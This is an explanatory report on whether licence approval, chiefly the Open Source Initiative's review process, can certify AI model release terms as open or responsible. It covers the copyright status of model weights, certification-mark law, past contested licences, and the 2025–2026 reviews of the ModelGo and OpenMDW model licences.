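# Certifying responsible release terms for AI models through licence approval

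## What licence approval is, and what it can certify

Developers release AI models under a licence, a usage policy or a contract, whose terms set out what recipients may do with the model. Licence approval is an outside body's decision that the text of a licence meets the body's published criteria. The practice comes from software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, keeps a list of licences that it recognises as open source, and companies and public bodies can rely on the list instead of debating each licence afresh. Governments now also refer to the list for AI. The glossary of "open" AI terms that the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed in May 2026 directs readers to it for recognised open-source licences.

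OSI approval is a judgement about the freedom a licence gives, not about harm. Some policymakers have wondered whether approval could do more. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, listed as one option that a government agency could review and approve model licences before developers release a model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote that passage to show how much policymakers expect from release terms. They think the expectation is mostly misplaced, partly because of what a model is.

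### What a release contains

Developers release a model as a set of files. The largest holds the weights, a very long table of numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A developer may also publish the code needed to run the model, the code used to train it, the training data, and documentation, usually a "model card" describing what the model can do and where it fails. Developers decide separately whether to publish each component. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the example of a model where the code for running it is public but the weights are private.

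An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The G7 ministers use "Open Weights" more strictly, for downloadable models under an open-source licence. They class models whose licences restrict commercial use, regions or applications as "Weights Available". According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 were Open Weights and 20 were Weights Available. None qualified as open-source AI, for which the ministers also require the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

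### Licences and terms of service

A licence is permission from the owner of a right, such as the copyright in a program, to do things the owner could otherwise forbid, like copying, changing or passing on the program. The owner can attach conditions, and a recipient who breaks them loses the permission and becomes an infringer. Nobody has to sign or click anything for a licence to take effect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that US courts treat open-source licences as grants from the owner to the public. The popular Apache 2.0 licence expressly does not require the recipient's acceptance.

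Terms of service are a contract, which needs agreement from both sides. The developer of a closed model can ask for that agreement when a customer opens an account, and can enforce the terms without going to court by closing the account. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had tried any other enforcement, such as seeking damages or an injunction against a user who broke its terms.

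A developer that has published its weights cannot enforce its terms by closing a user's account, because copies run on machines it cannot see. It has to rely on the law, but many developers give themselves little legal basis for enforcement. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. They found an explicit licence for 425 of them and a usage policy for only 106. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Most of the Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, and Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that sit behind a link when the user had no notice of them. Even a user who had read the policy could argue that Apache 2.0 had already granted broader rights without those limits.

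### Whether copyright covers weights

A copyright licence presupposes a copyright. For program code that is settled; for weights it is not, and the doubt is serious.

US copyright protects only what a human has authored. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, since the person describes the picture and the machine determines how to make it. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual weights, and nobody writes them as a programmer writes code. The two also argue that copyright law excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look much like a method of operation.

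Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which copyright protects even though no human writes or reads it. Object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer did write, they argue, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also doubt that weights could count as a protected compilation of the training data, because developers mostly do not own that data and assemble it automatically. Their argument seems the better one, though no court has tested it. Chae and colleagues lean the same way, citing Henderson and Lemley, and describe the precedent as unsettled. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". The foundation publishes its own model licence, written to cover more than copyright, so Dolan has a stake in the answer.

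The EU, unlike the United States, gives databases a right of their own, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* examines whether that right extends to weights. If neither copyright nor the database right applies, the result is the same as in the United States: most open licences are not triggered by unprotected material, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*.

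People often confuse this question with whether weights contain copies of the works a model learned from. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers to that second question within days of each other. The Munich ruling affects what authors and publishers can demand from developers, but it does not give developers any right in the weights that they could license.

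Whether copyright covers a model's weights affects whom the developer can sue. Suppose a developer publishes weights under a licence that forbids surveillance. A start-up downloads them, retrains them slightly and reposts the result under a licence with no restrictions. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly do this. A camera company then downloads the start-up's version and builds a system for tracking crowds. If copyright covers the weights, the camera company is copying without permission, and the developer can sue it. If copyright does not cover them, the developer has at most a contract with the start-up, and the camera company never agreed to its terms.

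Even the claim against the start-up could fail, because US federal copyright law can override a contract that amounts to a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful use are more likely to survive this challenge than bans on building competing models. A term against impersonating real people, for instance, protects something other than control over copying.

A body can still approve a licence when nobody knows whether a court would enforce it, because a reviewer can check the text against the criteria. For an open-source approval, this doubt does limited damage. If the developer owns no rights in the weights, recipients are roughly as free as the licence would have made them, though less sure of it. However, conditions requiring them to share their own changes would lose their force. The doubt is a bigger problem for a body that approves use restrictions as responsible,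 because those restrictions protect people only if they are binding.

### The parts of a certification scheme

Certification is a wider idea than licence approval. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification as an independent body attesting that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets set requirements, typically by issuing a mark or label. A certification scheme needs written criteria and an object, meaning the thing judged. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, the object can be a product, a process, a claim, a person or a whole organisation. An assessor gathers evidence about the object by reading, testing or auditing, and decides whether it meets the criteria. Outsiders learn the result from a mark or a place on a public list, and the scheme needs a sanction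 for anyone who uses the mark without having earned it.

The usual sanction comes from trademark law. In the United States, a body can register a certification mark, which others put on their goods and the owner polices. According to Justia's *Certification Marks Under the Law*, the owner must set standards and control how others use the mark, and may not sell the certified goods itself. It also may not refuse to certify anyone who meets the standard. The law firm Finnegan explains that this rule keeps owners from applying secret or subjective criteria, and that a defendant accused of misusing the mark can try to have it invalidated if the owner has broken the rule.

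Under this rule, if a mark meant "responsible" but the certifier's written criteria covered only licence wording, the certifier would have to certify any licence whose wording passed, even one from a company it distrusted. However, the certifier's power over its mark does not depend on copyright in weights, so it could sue a developer for displaying the mark falsely even where the developer could not sue anyone for misusing the model.

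The assurance a certificate gives does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the ISO/IEC text on attestation that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

### Who decides

The cheapest arrangement is self-declaration, in which developers compare their own terms with a standard and announce that they comply. The words "open source" on a model's web page are often only a self-declaration, and the G7 ministers were referring to such labels when they warned against "open washing".

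A community body can approve licences because the people who write and use the material accept it as a judge. The OSI is such a body. It has no powers from the state, and its authority lasts as long as others defer to it. It does not fit easily into the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which counts an assessment as third-party only if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Organisations that represent users count as second parties, and the OSI arguably belongs with them. The vocabulary reserves "certification" for third parties and has no term for an attestation by a second party, so on a strict reading an approved licence is not a certified one.

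Accredited certification adds another layer of checking. The certifier is independent of both the seller and the buyer, and an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, has examined whether the certifier is competent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group observes that certifiers and applicants will not pay for this without signs that buyers want the certificate.

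In a legal test, legislators write the criteria into a statute, a regulator or court applies them, and the outcome changes what the developer must do. No mark is needed. The EU AI Act contains such a test for free and open-source licences. A government could go further and forbid release until a model passes. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, meaning a government permit rather than a copyright permission. Some companies and safety groups told NTIA they favoured permits for the most capable models. Others objected that permits would shield large incumbents from smaller rivals.

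### What they can certify

Whoever decides, the result depends on whether they assess the licence text or the whole release. A licence text is the easiest thing to judge because it is short and public, its wording is fixed for each version, and one approval covers every model released under it. Judging a whole release takes more work because the assessor has to check which files the developer has published for each model, and on what terms.

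Certifying a model's behaviour requires tests, and the result holds only for the version tested. This is a severe limit for open weights, because anyone can retrain the model after the test, and Henderson and Lemley report that developers have no reliable way to prevent harmful modification. Certifying a developer's practices, such as how it tests models before release or handles reports of misuse, requires access to the company, because most of the evidence is inside it. The assessor also has to return, because practices change.

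A finding about one of these objects is easy to mistake for a finding about another. An approved licence can accompany an untested model. Documentation can mislead in the same way. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 376 of their 500 models, but the safety sections often contained general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, that named no test or result. An assessor checking whether the release included safety documentation could pass such a model and learn very little about its behaviour.

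### Freedom criteria and safety criteria

Under freedom criteria, a licence must let every recipient use, study, modify and share the material for any purpose. The G7 glossary has a short version, under which an open-source licence "permits use, inspection, modification, and redistribution without restrictions". A careful reader can usually tell whether a licence passes by reading it. The OSI's definition is longer and bars discrimination against fields of endeavour, so the surveillance clause in the example above would fail.

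Safety criteria concern whether a release, its terms or its developer guards against harm. NTIA quotes one from a framework by the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC: "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". Reading a licence could not establish that. A narrower criterion might require only that the licence forbid certain uses. A reader could check this as easily as a freedom criterion, but a pass would show only that the licence contains the prohibition, not that it has stopped anyone.

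A body that tried to approve release terms as responsible, in the way that the OSI approves them as open source, would face problems of both evidence and authority. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argues that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle what responsible AI means, and that governments should set the aims before certifiers start. Henderson and Lemley also want statutes, not private terms, to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. The history of "open source" suggests that governments need not go first. Developers and users worked out the term among themselves, and the G7 ministers took it up decades later, after what the OSI describes as a three-month partnership with them. But those developers and users had largely agreed on what they meant by a free licence, whereas AI developers' usage policies, as Chae and colleagues note, still follow no common standard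 on what to forbid.

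## How the Open Source Initiative reviews licences

The OSI runs the oldest working licence-approval scheme, and it judges only the text of a licence. It uses the Open Source Definition (OSD), a list of ten criteria that OSI co-founder Bruce Perens developed in the 1990s. He adapted them from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a version of the Linux operating system. The current wording dates from 2007 and was written for computer programs.

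### The ten criteria

The OSI gives a short rationale for each of the criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). In summary:

1. Anyone may sell the software or give it away as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
2. The program comes with its source code, in the form a programmer would choose for making changes.
3. Recipients may modify the software and distribute the result under the same terms.
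4. An author may insist that changes travel as separate patches, or under a new name, but must let people distribute software built from the changed code.
5. The licence does not discriminate against persons or groups.
6. The licence does not discriminate against fields of endeavour.
7. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights, with no further licence to sign.
8. The rights do not depend on the program being part of a particular product.
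9. The licence places no restrictions on other software that people distribute alongside it.
10. No term depends on a particular technology or style of interface.

Criteria 5 and 6 matter most for AI release terms. Criterion 5 reads in full, "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Under criterion 6, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field of activity. The criterion's two examples are business and genetic research.

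A use restriction withholds permission for named uses, so it always singles out a field. Criterion 6 makes no exception for fields that most people would want closed. Its rationale is narrower than its wording, since the OSI's stated aim was to prevent "license traps" that keep commercial users out. The OSI does not read the criterion as allowing a ban on surveillance, though someone could argue that such a ban violates its wording but not its purpose. The OSI's *Common reasons for rejection of licenses* puts non-commercial and ethical clauses in a single entry, as attempts to limit where, why and how people can use software.

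The rule is absolute partly because restrictions on use can outlast their purpose and accumulate. The University of California at Berkeley once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. The clause remained after apartheid ended, because anyone who had built on the program had to keep the restriction in their own version. An expiry date would have solved that problem, but restrictions would still accumulate. Users of a program built from forty components, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to obey all forty lists.

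The OSD does not change the law, so governments can still punish harmful uses of open-source software. However, the software's author cannot use the licence to prohibit further uses. For instance, a licence may warn recipients about export controls and remind them to comply, but it may not make those controls a term of the licence.

Many approved licences require recipients to keep the author's name on the code, and some require them to publish their own changes under the same licence (known as copyleft or share-alike). The consultancy Meshed Insights (2021) calls these requirements conditions rather than restrictions, because anyone who complies can still use, improve and share the software however they like. By contrast, a surveillance company could comply with a ban on surveillance only by giving up its business.

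The line between a condition and a ban is not always clear, because a heavy enough condition can stop a business as surely as a ban. *Open Source is Discrimination* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how opponents of share-alike licences exploit this by picking one of the vaguer criteria, usually 5 or 6, and arguing that the licence discriminates against whatever they want to do.

Criterion 10 matters for AI models because it is uncertain whether copyright protects their weights. The OSI aimed it at licences that demand an explicit gesture of assent, such as clicking "I agree" before a download. A developer who could not rely on copyright would want that click because it helps to form a contract. Requiring it could therefore keep the licence from gaining approval, even though it would make the terms easier to enforce.

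### From submission to vote

The Open Source Initiative's *The License Review process* (2006), which the OSI last revised in 2024, divides licences into two kinds. A legacy licence has been in use for at least five years by more than twenty projects with unrelated maintainers. Every other licence counts as new and has to meet stricter standards.

Anyone may submit a licence, although for a new one the OSI prefers to hear from the licence steward, the person or organisation that maintains the text. The submitter joins the public license-review mailing list and sends in the full text, along with a statement that the licence complies with the OSD, and specifically with criteria 3, 5, 6 and 9. The OSI's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply* describes these four as historically the most troublesome. A steward whose licence restricts use could not honestly make this statement.

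The submitter names the projects that already use the licence and gives contact details for its steward. For a new licence, the submitter must explain what gap it fills, compare it with the most similar approved licences and describe any legal review it has had. The published requirements do not include a fee.

Anyone can join the list and comment. The OSI tells submitters that these comments are only suggestions. It does not allow edits during a review, so a steward who wants to change a clause has to withdraw the licence and submit a new version. The OSI aims to decide within 60 days of the first submission or 30 days after a revised version, whichever is later, but it can extend the deadline.

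The process was less open in 2006, when the OSI asked submitters for a lawyer's analysis of each paragraph of the licence and kept that analysis confidential. Galoppini (2006), in *Licensing*, called this arrangement partially opaque.

The OSI's License Committee follows the discussion and asks for more if it finds no consensus. No single person, not even a director, can approve a licence, reject it or insist on a change. Once the committee sees a consensus, its chair sends a recommendation to the board of directors, with a copy to the mailing list, and the board votes.

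The review process can take a while. On 4 September 2025 the committee announced that it had recommended rejecting the AFN licence and that the board would vote that month. The board did not vote until late November, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025-11-21 Board Meeting* (2025). Josh Berkus, then the committee's chair, confirmed the result to the list on 4 December in *AFN-License* (Berkus, 2025).

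A legacy licence only has to meet the OSD, and reviewers consider how people have long understood its wording. A new licence must be reusable by any licensor and may not put the licensor in a structurally better position than the people who receive the software. Any ambiguity in its terms must make no material difference, and every possible variation in how it applies must meet the OSD. It must also be possible to comply with the licence on the day it is submitted.

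The OSI does not treat its earlier approvals as binding, even for a licence with the same terms. Past cases still influence later reviews, and some have affected the rules.

### What "OSI Approved" protects

The OSI adds each licence it approves to a public list, and people may then call that licence "OSI Approved". The OSI owns that phrase but not the words "open source", which it tried to register before letting the application lapse in 1999. Eric Raymond, then its president, explained in a statement preserved in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007) that the US Patent and Trademark Office would almost certainly find "open source" too descriptive. The OSI instead announced a certification mark, "OSI Certified", for software under licences it had approved.

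The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists the current version of its approval mark, "OSI Approved Open Source License", as a registered trademark. Mitchell (2020), in *Open Source Property*, found four US registrations in the OSI's name and none for "open source" alone. A developer who calls a restricted model "open source" therefore infringes none of those four marks. If a developer falsely displays "OSI Approved", the OSI has grounds for a trademark complaint, and its guidelines allow ten days after written notice to change or stop the use.

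The guidelines also limit the mark to licences, so nobody may use it to imply that the OSI is responsible for a product's performance. Anyone who distributes software under both approved and unapproved licences on the same website needs written permission to use the OSI's marks. If weights count as software, this rule would apply to a common kind of AI release, in which the code is under Apache 2.0 and the weights are under the developer's own terms.

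Companies and public bodies rely on the OSI's list of approved licences out of custom. *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (FOSS Force, 2026) describes the OSI as the ultimate arbiter of what is open source, but notes that no law stops anyone from calling any licence open source.

Some lawyers think users rely too heavily on the OSI's list of approved licences. Mitchell (2019), in *Rely on OSI*, argues that the list contains many problematic outliers, because expedience, fashion and internal politics have influenced approvals and make mistakes hard to correct. Mitchell advises users to read the licence itself. According to Mitchell, the most common misunderstanding is that any approved licence will suit a commercial product, when some copyleft licences impose duties that a company may be unable to accept.

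The OSI will not recommend licences for particular uses, because it lacks the resources and thinks the job belongs to lawyers and advisers who know the project. *The License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations* sets out this policy. The working group had also planned to consider how to remove licences from the OSI's list of approved licences, but never got to it. It explained that removal is hard because the OSI would first have to learn who relies on a licence and how a change of status would affect them.

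The list may also leave out licences that meet the definition. In *License List Working Group*, the Open Source Initiative accepts that it may have left suitable licences off, partly to avoid listing many near-identical ones.

### Four licences that tested the rules

The oldest of the four is a joke that people had to take seriously. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, released software for it under the text of the permissive MIT licence with one sentence added: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He liked to tell audiences that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exception, and that he gave IBM, its customers, partners and minions permission to do evil.

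The JSON licence is not on the OSI's list. The Free Software Foundation, which keeps its own list, classes it as non-free, reasoning that a court might refuse to enforce the added sentence but that users cannot assume so. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under the licence. The sentence would fail criterion 6 because it restricts use, and it would fail the rule about ambiguity because nobody can tell what it restricts.

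In September 2019, during protests over software companies' contracts with US immigration authorities, the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License. It was a permissive licence with an added clause forbidding uses that knowingly harm people, and Ehmke tied later versions to international human rights standards. The OSI publicly objected to any suggestion that it was an open-source licence. FOSS Force's *OSI License Review Working Group Seeks Input on Changes* lists it among the ethical licences that fail the Open Source Definition. Ehmke responded by questioning the definition, arguing that developers should be able to refuse their work to people who would use it for abuse. The two sides understood each other but disagreed about whether software freedom should come before preventing harm, and redrafting the clause could not have settled that.

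The Server Side Public License (SSPL) has no list of forbidden uses. MongoDB, a database company, wrote it in 2018 because cloud providers were selling its software as a service. MongoDB extended the duty to share in an approved copyleft licence. Anyone offering the software as a service had to publish the code for the whole service under the SSPL, including the programs for monitoring, backup and hosting.

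MongoDB submitted its Server Side Public License (SSPL) in October 2018. Critics on the mailing list argued that it singled out one kind of business, contrary to criterion 6, and imposed terms on other people's software, contrary to criterion 9. A cloud provider would also have had to release under the SSPL some programs that it had no right to relicense. MongoDB withdrew the submission in March 2019, saying that the consensus needed for approval did not exist. The review rules now use the SSPL as their example of a licence that nobody could currently comply with. The SSPL is hard to reconcile with the idea that conditions are acceptable and restrictions are not, since its only fault was that its conditions were too burdensome.

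The OSI approved the Cryptographic Autonomy License in February 2020. Van Lindberg, a lawyer, drafted it for Holo, a company building software for peer-to-peer applications, which wanted to stop operators from withholding their users' data. Anyone who runs the software for other people must let them have their own data and may not use cryptographic keys to lock them out. Perens resigned from the OSI the month before the vote, arguing that the licence did not respect freedom and that people should be able to use open-source software without hiring a lawyer.

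The OSI approved the Cryptographic Autonomy License with its protective clause. Unlike the Hippocratic License, it does not exclude any field of use, so a hospital, an advertiser and a police force can all run the software on the same terms. A licence for an AI model could perhaps take the same approach, for example by requiring every operator to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The OSI might still refuse such a licence, but it is much more likely to accept a duty that applies to every user than a ban on some users.

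### Rejection for lack of "software freedom"

The stated purpose of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) review is to check that a licence meets the Open Source Definition (OSD) and provides software freedom. If the consensus on the license-review list is that a licence fails to ensure software freedom, the OSI may reject it for that reason alone, even if reviewers "cannot identify a specific aspect of the OSD" or of the other standards that it breaks. The rules from 2021 already required software freedom, and in 2026 reviewers argued over whether to apply the idea to a licence for AI models.

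The argument for such a rule is that drafters keep inventing licence terms that nobody had in mind in the 1990s. Mitchell (2018) made a related point in *OSD Copyleft Regulation*, written while the SSPL was under review. The people who wrote the OSD had not faced the new questions about copyleft, Mitchell argued, so anyone who wants to regulate it properly has to look beyond the definition's text. Without some discretion beyond that text, the OSI would have to approve any licence that cleverly evaded the OSD until it amended the definition.

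The OSI can reject a licence that meets all ten criteria of the Open Source Definition, and its steward may have no particular clause to fix. This kind of judgement fits poorly with US law on certification marks, under which a mark's owner may not refuse anyone who meets its standard. The OSI could answer that software freedom is part of its standard and is debated on a public mailing list. That answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of subjectivity, because the review rules do not define software freedom.

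The OSI has ten criteria that a careful reader can mostly apply to a licence's text, but it still keeps expert consensus as a fallback. A body that certified terms as responsible would have to rely on expert judgement far more often.

### Capacity and legitimacy in 2026

The OSI's reviewers spend much of their time on licences that are unlikely to be approved. In February the board rejected IDCIYMI-1.0 because some possible variations of it broke the Open Source Definition, and the Project Tick GPL because its drafting was too ambiguous to tell whether it complied. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026) also records one approval, of a long-standing licence from the US standards agency NIST.

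In May the board rejected four more licences, including one named after Dolby's Atmos and Vision formats, without recording its reasons in the minutes. In June it approved two old Python licences and refused a Russian translation of the ISC licence, which is already on the list in English. The directors said in the Open Source Initiative's *2026-06-29 Board Meeting* (2026) that they cannot certify translations and often cannot check them, and they resolved not to approve any in future. Across the three meetings the board approved three legacy licences and rejected seven others.

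In December 2025 the Open Source Initiative's board rejected the Orivex Syscall License, partly for drafting faults and partly because its submitter had not answered legal feedback (Open Source Initiative, *2025-12-19 Board Meeting*, 2025). In May 2026 the board authorised the License Committee to reject submissions by itself when a submitter ignores requests for information or does not explain how they have responded to constructive feedback (Open Source Initiative, *2026-05-22 Board Meeting*, 2026).

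The change should save the board time, but it also lets the committee refuse some licences without a board vote. The committee needs to use the second ground carefully. Submitters are free to decline suggestions, so the committee would be going beyond the rule if it treated a refusal to make changes as a failure to respond.

The OSI is also short of money. In January the directors heard that its "runway is short" because its next grant from the Sloan Foundation was late, as the Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) records. The OSI charges no fee for reviews, so grants and sponsors have to cover the cost. It therefore avoids a common weakness of certifiers, taking money from the people they judge, but sponsors can have interests too. In June the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a fellowship to study open-source AI, with Google among its sponsors. The fellow's work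 will include analysing recent models such as Gemma 4, which Google makes.

The directors who vote on licences also choose their own successors. The OSI held public board elections for fourteen years, but the results were only advisory, though the sitting directors usually followed them. The 2025 election ended bitterly. The OSI refused the nomination of Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, for missing a deadline set in Coordinated Universal Time. According to FOSS Force's *OSI’s Roster of Board Election Candidates Doesn’t Include Faraone*, Faraone's supporters said that the OSI's website had given no time zone and that the nomination was three hours early by Pacific time, the local time of both Faraone and the OSI.

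Two other candidates, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, fell out with the OSI over an agreement that all candidates had to sign. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* (2025) quotes the executive director, Stefano Maffulli, telling Kuhn that the two had signed a different text from the one the board sent them. Kuhn accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots. FOSS Force reports that several of the disqualified candidates opposed the Open Source AI Definition, the OSI's 2024 criteria for whole AI systems, so many people saw the dispute as about policy. Maffulli left the OSI that October.

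In January 2026 the board voted not to hold that spring's election, with only Berkus voting against. The interim director, Deb Bryant, had argued for this because only one of the three staff members who used to run elections remained and a new executive director was about to arrive. Bryant was blunter in public, calling the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable" in the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026). The board set up a working group and asked it to recommend, by September, a better way of choosing directors, and the OSI surveyed the community. The group published an update, the Open Source Initiative's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), on 2 December.

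The pause does not affect the validity of any approval, since the directors always had the final say over seats. The pause matters because the OSI has little besides its reputation to make anyone accept its decisions. LWN, which is read by Linux developers, reported the news in *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026). One reader commented that if the OSI and Debian ever disagreed about a licence, Debian's view would be the one to follow. Another replied that governments, regulators and large companies were less likely to ignore the OSI.

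## Two AI model licences under review, 2025–2026: ModelGo and OpenMDW

The OSI has been asked to review two sets of licences written for AI models. A researcher at the National University of Singapore submitted the first, ModelGo, in February 2025. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, submitted the second, OpenMDW-1.1, in August 2026. The foundation's legal executive, Michael Dolan, seems not to have heard of ModelGo. In *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the mailing-list thread about OpenMDW, the foundation said it knew of no earlier submission of this kind.

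McCoy Smith (2026), an OSI director, explained in that thread that the OSI checks AI licences against its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) as well as the OSD, but otherwise evaluates them like any other licence.

### ModelGo, from first draft to third resubmission

ModelGo began as academic work. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, 2024), a paper by Moming Duan and four co-authors, argued for standard model licences, and the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann drafted the licence texts. The submission, *ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0* (Duan, 2025), argued that existing licences all fit models badly. Ordinary software licences do not define a model, its outputs, or distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs). Creative Commons licences grant no patent rights, and other developers cannot reuse the licence Meta wrote for its Llama models. Duan also ruled out the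 Responsible AI Licences because their use restrictions break the OSD and carry over to every model built on the original.

Duan submitted three licences. ModelGo Zero was meant to be the most permissive, but its first version set several conditions for users. They had to obey all applicable laws and could share the model's outputs only with a notice that these might contain AI-generated content. Distilled models counted as derivatives, so anyone who trained a new model on a ModelGo model's outputs had to pass on the licence with it. The licensor could also terminate the licence of anyone who sued the licensor over any intellectual property right in the model, and that person then had to delete the model.

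Reviewers first objected to the clause requiring licensees to obey the law. Chestek (2025), a lawyer who was then an OSI director but wrote in a personal capacity, replied within days that the OSI was unlikely to approve a licence with that restriction. Another reviewer, Eric Schultz, pointed out that the state already enforces its laws and does not need a licensor's help. Duan's lawyer wanted to keep the clause to protect licensors from liability for illegal use, and Duan could not think of anyone it would harm.

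A licence that requires users to obey the law could harm people who break unjust laws. A journalist who used the model to write an article that a government had banned would have breached the licence as well as the law, and the licensor could have terminated it. A duty to obey the law is about the mildest use restriction possible, so its poor reception suggests that the OSI would also object to a stronger one.

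Chestek's other main objection was to an annex, a one-page table of ticks and crosses summarising what the licence allowed. One row, under the heading "Responsible AI", showed that the licence had no use restrictions. Chestek feared that someone would change the cross to a tick and still call the result ModelGo Zero, passing off a restricted model as open source. Chestek also disliked a clause that sent disputes to the courts of the licensor's home country, because in practice such clauses had caused more trouble than they prevented.

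The clause on outputs was harder to fault under the written criteria. In May 2025, after revising the licences, Duan noted that nobody had identified which part of the OSD the clause violated. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, agreed in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (Fontana, 2025) that it violated none, but pointed out that reviewers may also reject a licence for failing to ensure software freedom. He recalled an earlier submitter who had tried to extend copyleft to a program's output and argued that the OSI must approve the licence because no criterion forbade this.

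The duty to label AI-generated content did not exclude any field of use, but it let the licensor set terms for whatever people make with the model, as if the maker of a text editor set terms for every document written in it. A drafter who wants a safety duty in an approvable licence would do better to attach it to running the model than to its output.

Duan resubmitted the licences in June 2025. In July Berkus, for the OSI, apologised for the delay, saying that this was its first open-source AI licence and that it had asked more experts to look at it. Duan resubmitted them for the third time on 9 December, and those texts are still under review. They exclude distilled models from the definition of derivatives, so a developer can train a new model on a ModelGo model's outputs without the licence applying to the new model. Duan also removed the annex, the duty to obey the law, the output notice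 and the clause on courts.

The December text of ModelGo Zero sets no conditions on redistributing the model. It forbids using the licensor's name in advertising without consent, disclaims warranties and liability, and otherwise lets recipients do as they like. ModelGo Attribution requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence, keep existing notices, and mark and date any changes. Offering the model as an online service also counts as distribution, so a company that runs it behind a chatbot must give its users the licence and notices. Most permissive software licences would require this only if the company gave users a copy. Smith later noted that the third, share-alike licence appeared to have been withdrawn.

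A small dispute over outputs remained. The licences disclaim the licensor's liability for outputs, and Chestek thought that mentioning outputs might suggest users needed permission to create them. Chestek did not think the protection was worth that doubt, because the disclaimer would not defeat a claim by copyright owners or by "those whose loved one harmed themselves" after a model encouraged it. Duan answered that AI agents now write and run code on their own, which makes the risk from outputs real, and kept the wording. Chestek would not have rejected the licence over it. This was one of the few times harm to people came up in the review, and it was discussed in terms of who might be sued.

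The directors of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) heard in December that ModelGo was the first "serious" open-source AI licence they had received, according to the minutes. In January they heard that it was still under discussion. A post on the OSI's forum, *Question about the ModelGo license review status*, lists Duan's follow-up messages of 27 January, 26 May and 26 July, none of which had received a reply. In the last, Duan wrote that "we respectfully need an answer rather than continued silence", whether the answer was yes or no.

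Smith replied for the committee on 28 August. The committee works on a two-month cycle, which Smith counted from Duan's message of 26 May. That would have put the licences before the board in August, when it does not meet, so they went on the agenda for 24 September. But Duan had not changed the text in May and had written mainly to ask what was holding up the review. The OSI's own target of 30 days for a revised licence, counted from the December resubmission, had expired in early January. Smith named no outstanding objection to either licence.

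### The text of OpenMDW-1.1

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW with the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used AI toolkit, and released version 1.0 in 2025. It was meant for academics who wanted to publish every component of a model but struggled to work out which licence suited the weights, code, data and documentation. Under version 1.1, released in May 2026, copyright suits as well as patent suits end a recipient's licence. This was the only substantive change.

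The text Dolan submitted on 13 August has nine short paragraphs. Under the first, anyone who exercises the rights granted accepts the terms. This lets the provider argue that a contract exists even if copyright does not cover weights, without the compulsory click that criterion 10 forbids.

The second paragraph defines "Model Materials" as one or more models, including their architecture and parameters, together with any related data, documentation and software provided under the agreement. The third gives permission to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under all copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. The phrase follows the MIT licence, but MIT does not list those rights. It is unclear what law protects weights, so listing the rights gives the recipient permission under whichever one turns out to apply.

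The only duty OpenMDW places on people who share the material is in its fourth paragraph: they must include the licence and keep any copyright or origin notices that apply. Unlike Apache 2.0, it does not require them to list their changes. Under the sixth paragraph, the agreement places no restrictions or obligations on outputs. Dolan presented this as a response to commercial developers who try to control what customers do with a model's outputs. It also avoids the dispute over outputs that arose with ModelGo.

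The remaining paragraphs, except the fifth, are disclaimers. The material comes "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and the providers accept no liability. The eighth paragraph makes recipients "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material, getting any consents they need and investigating what the material contains.

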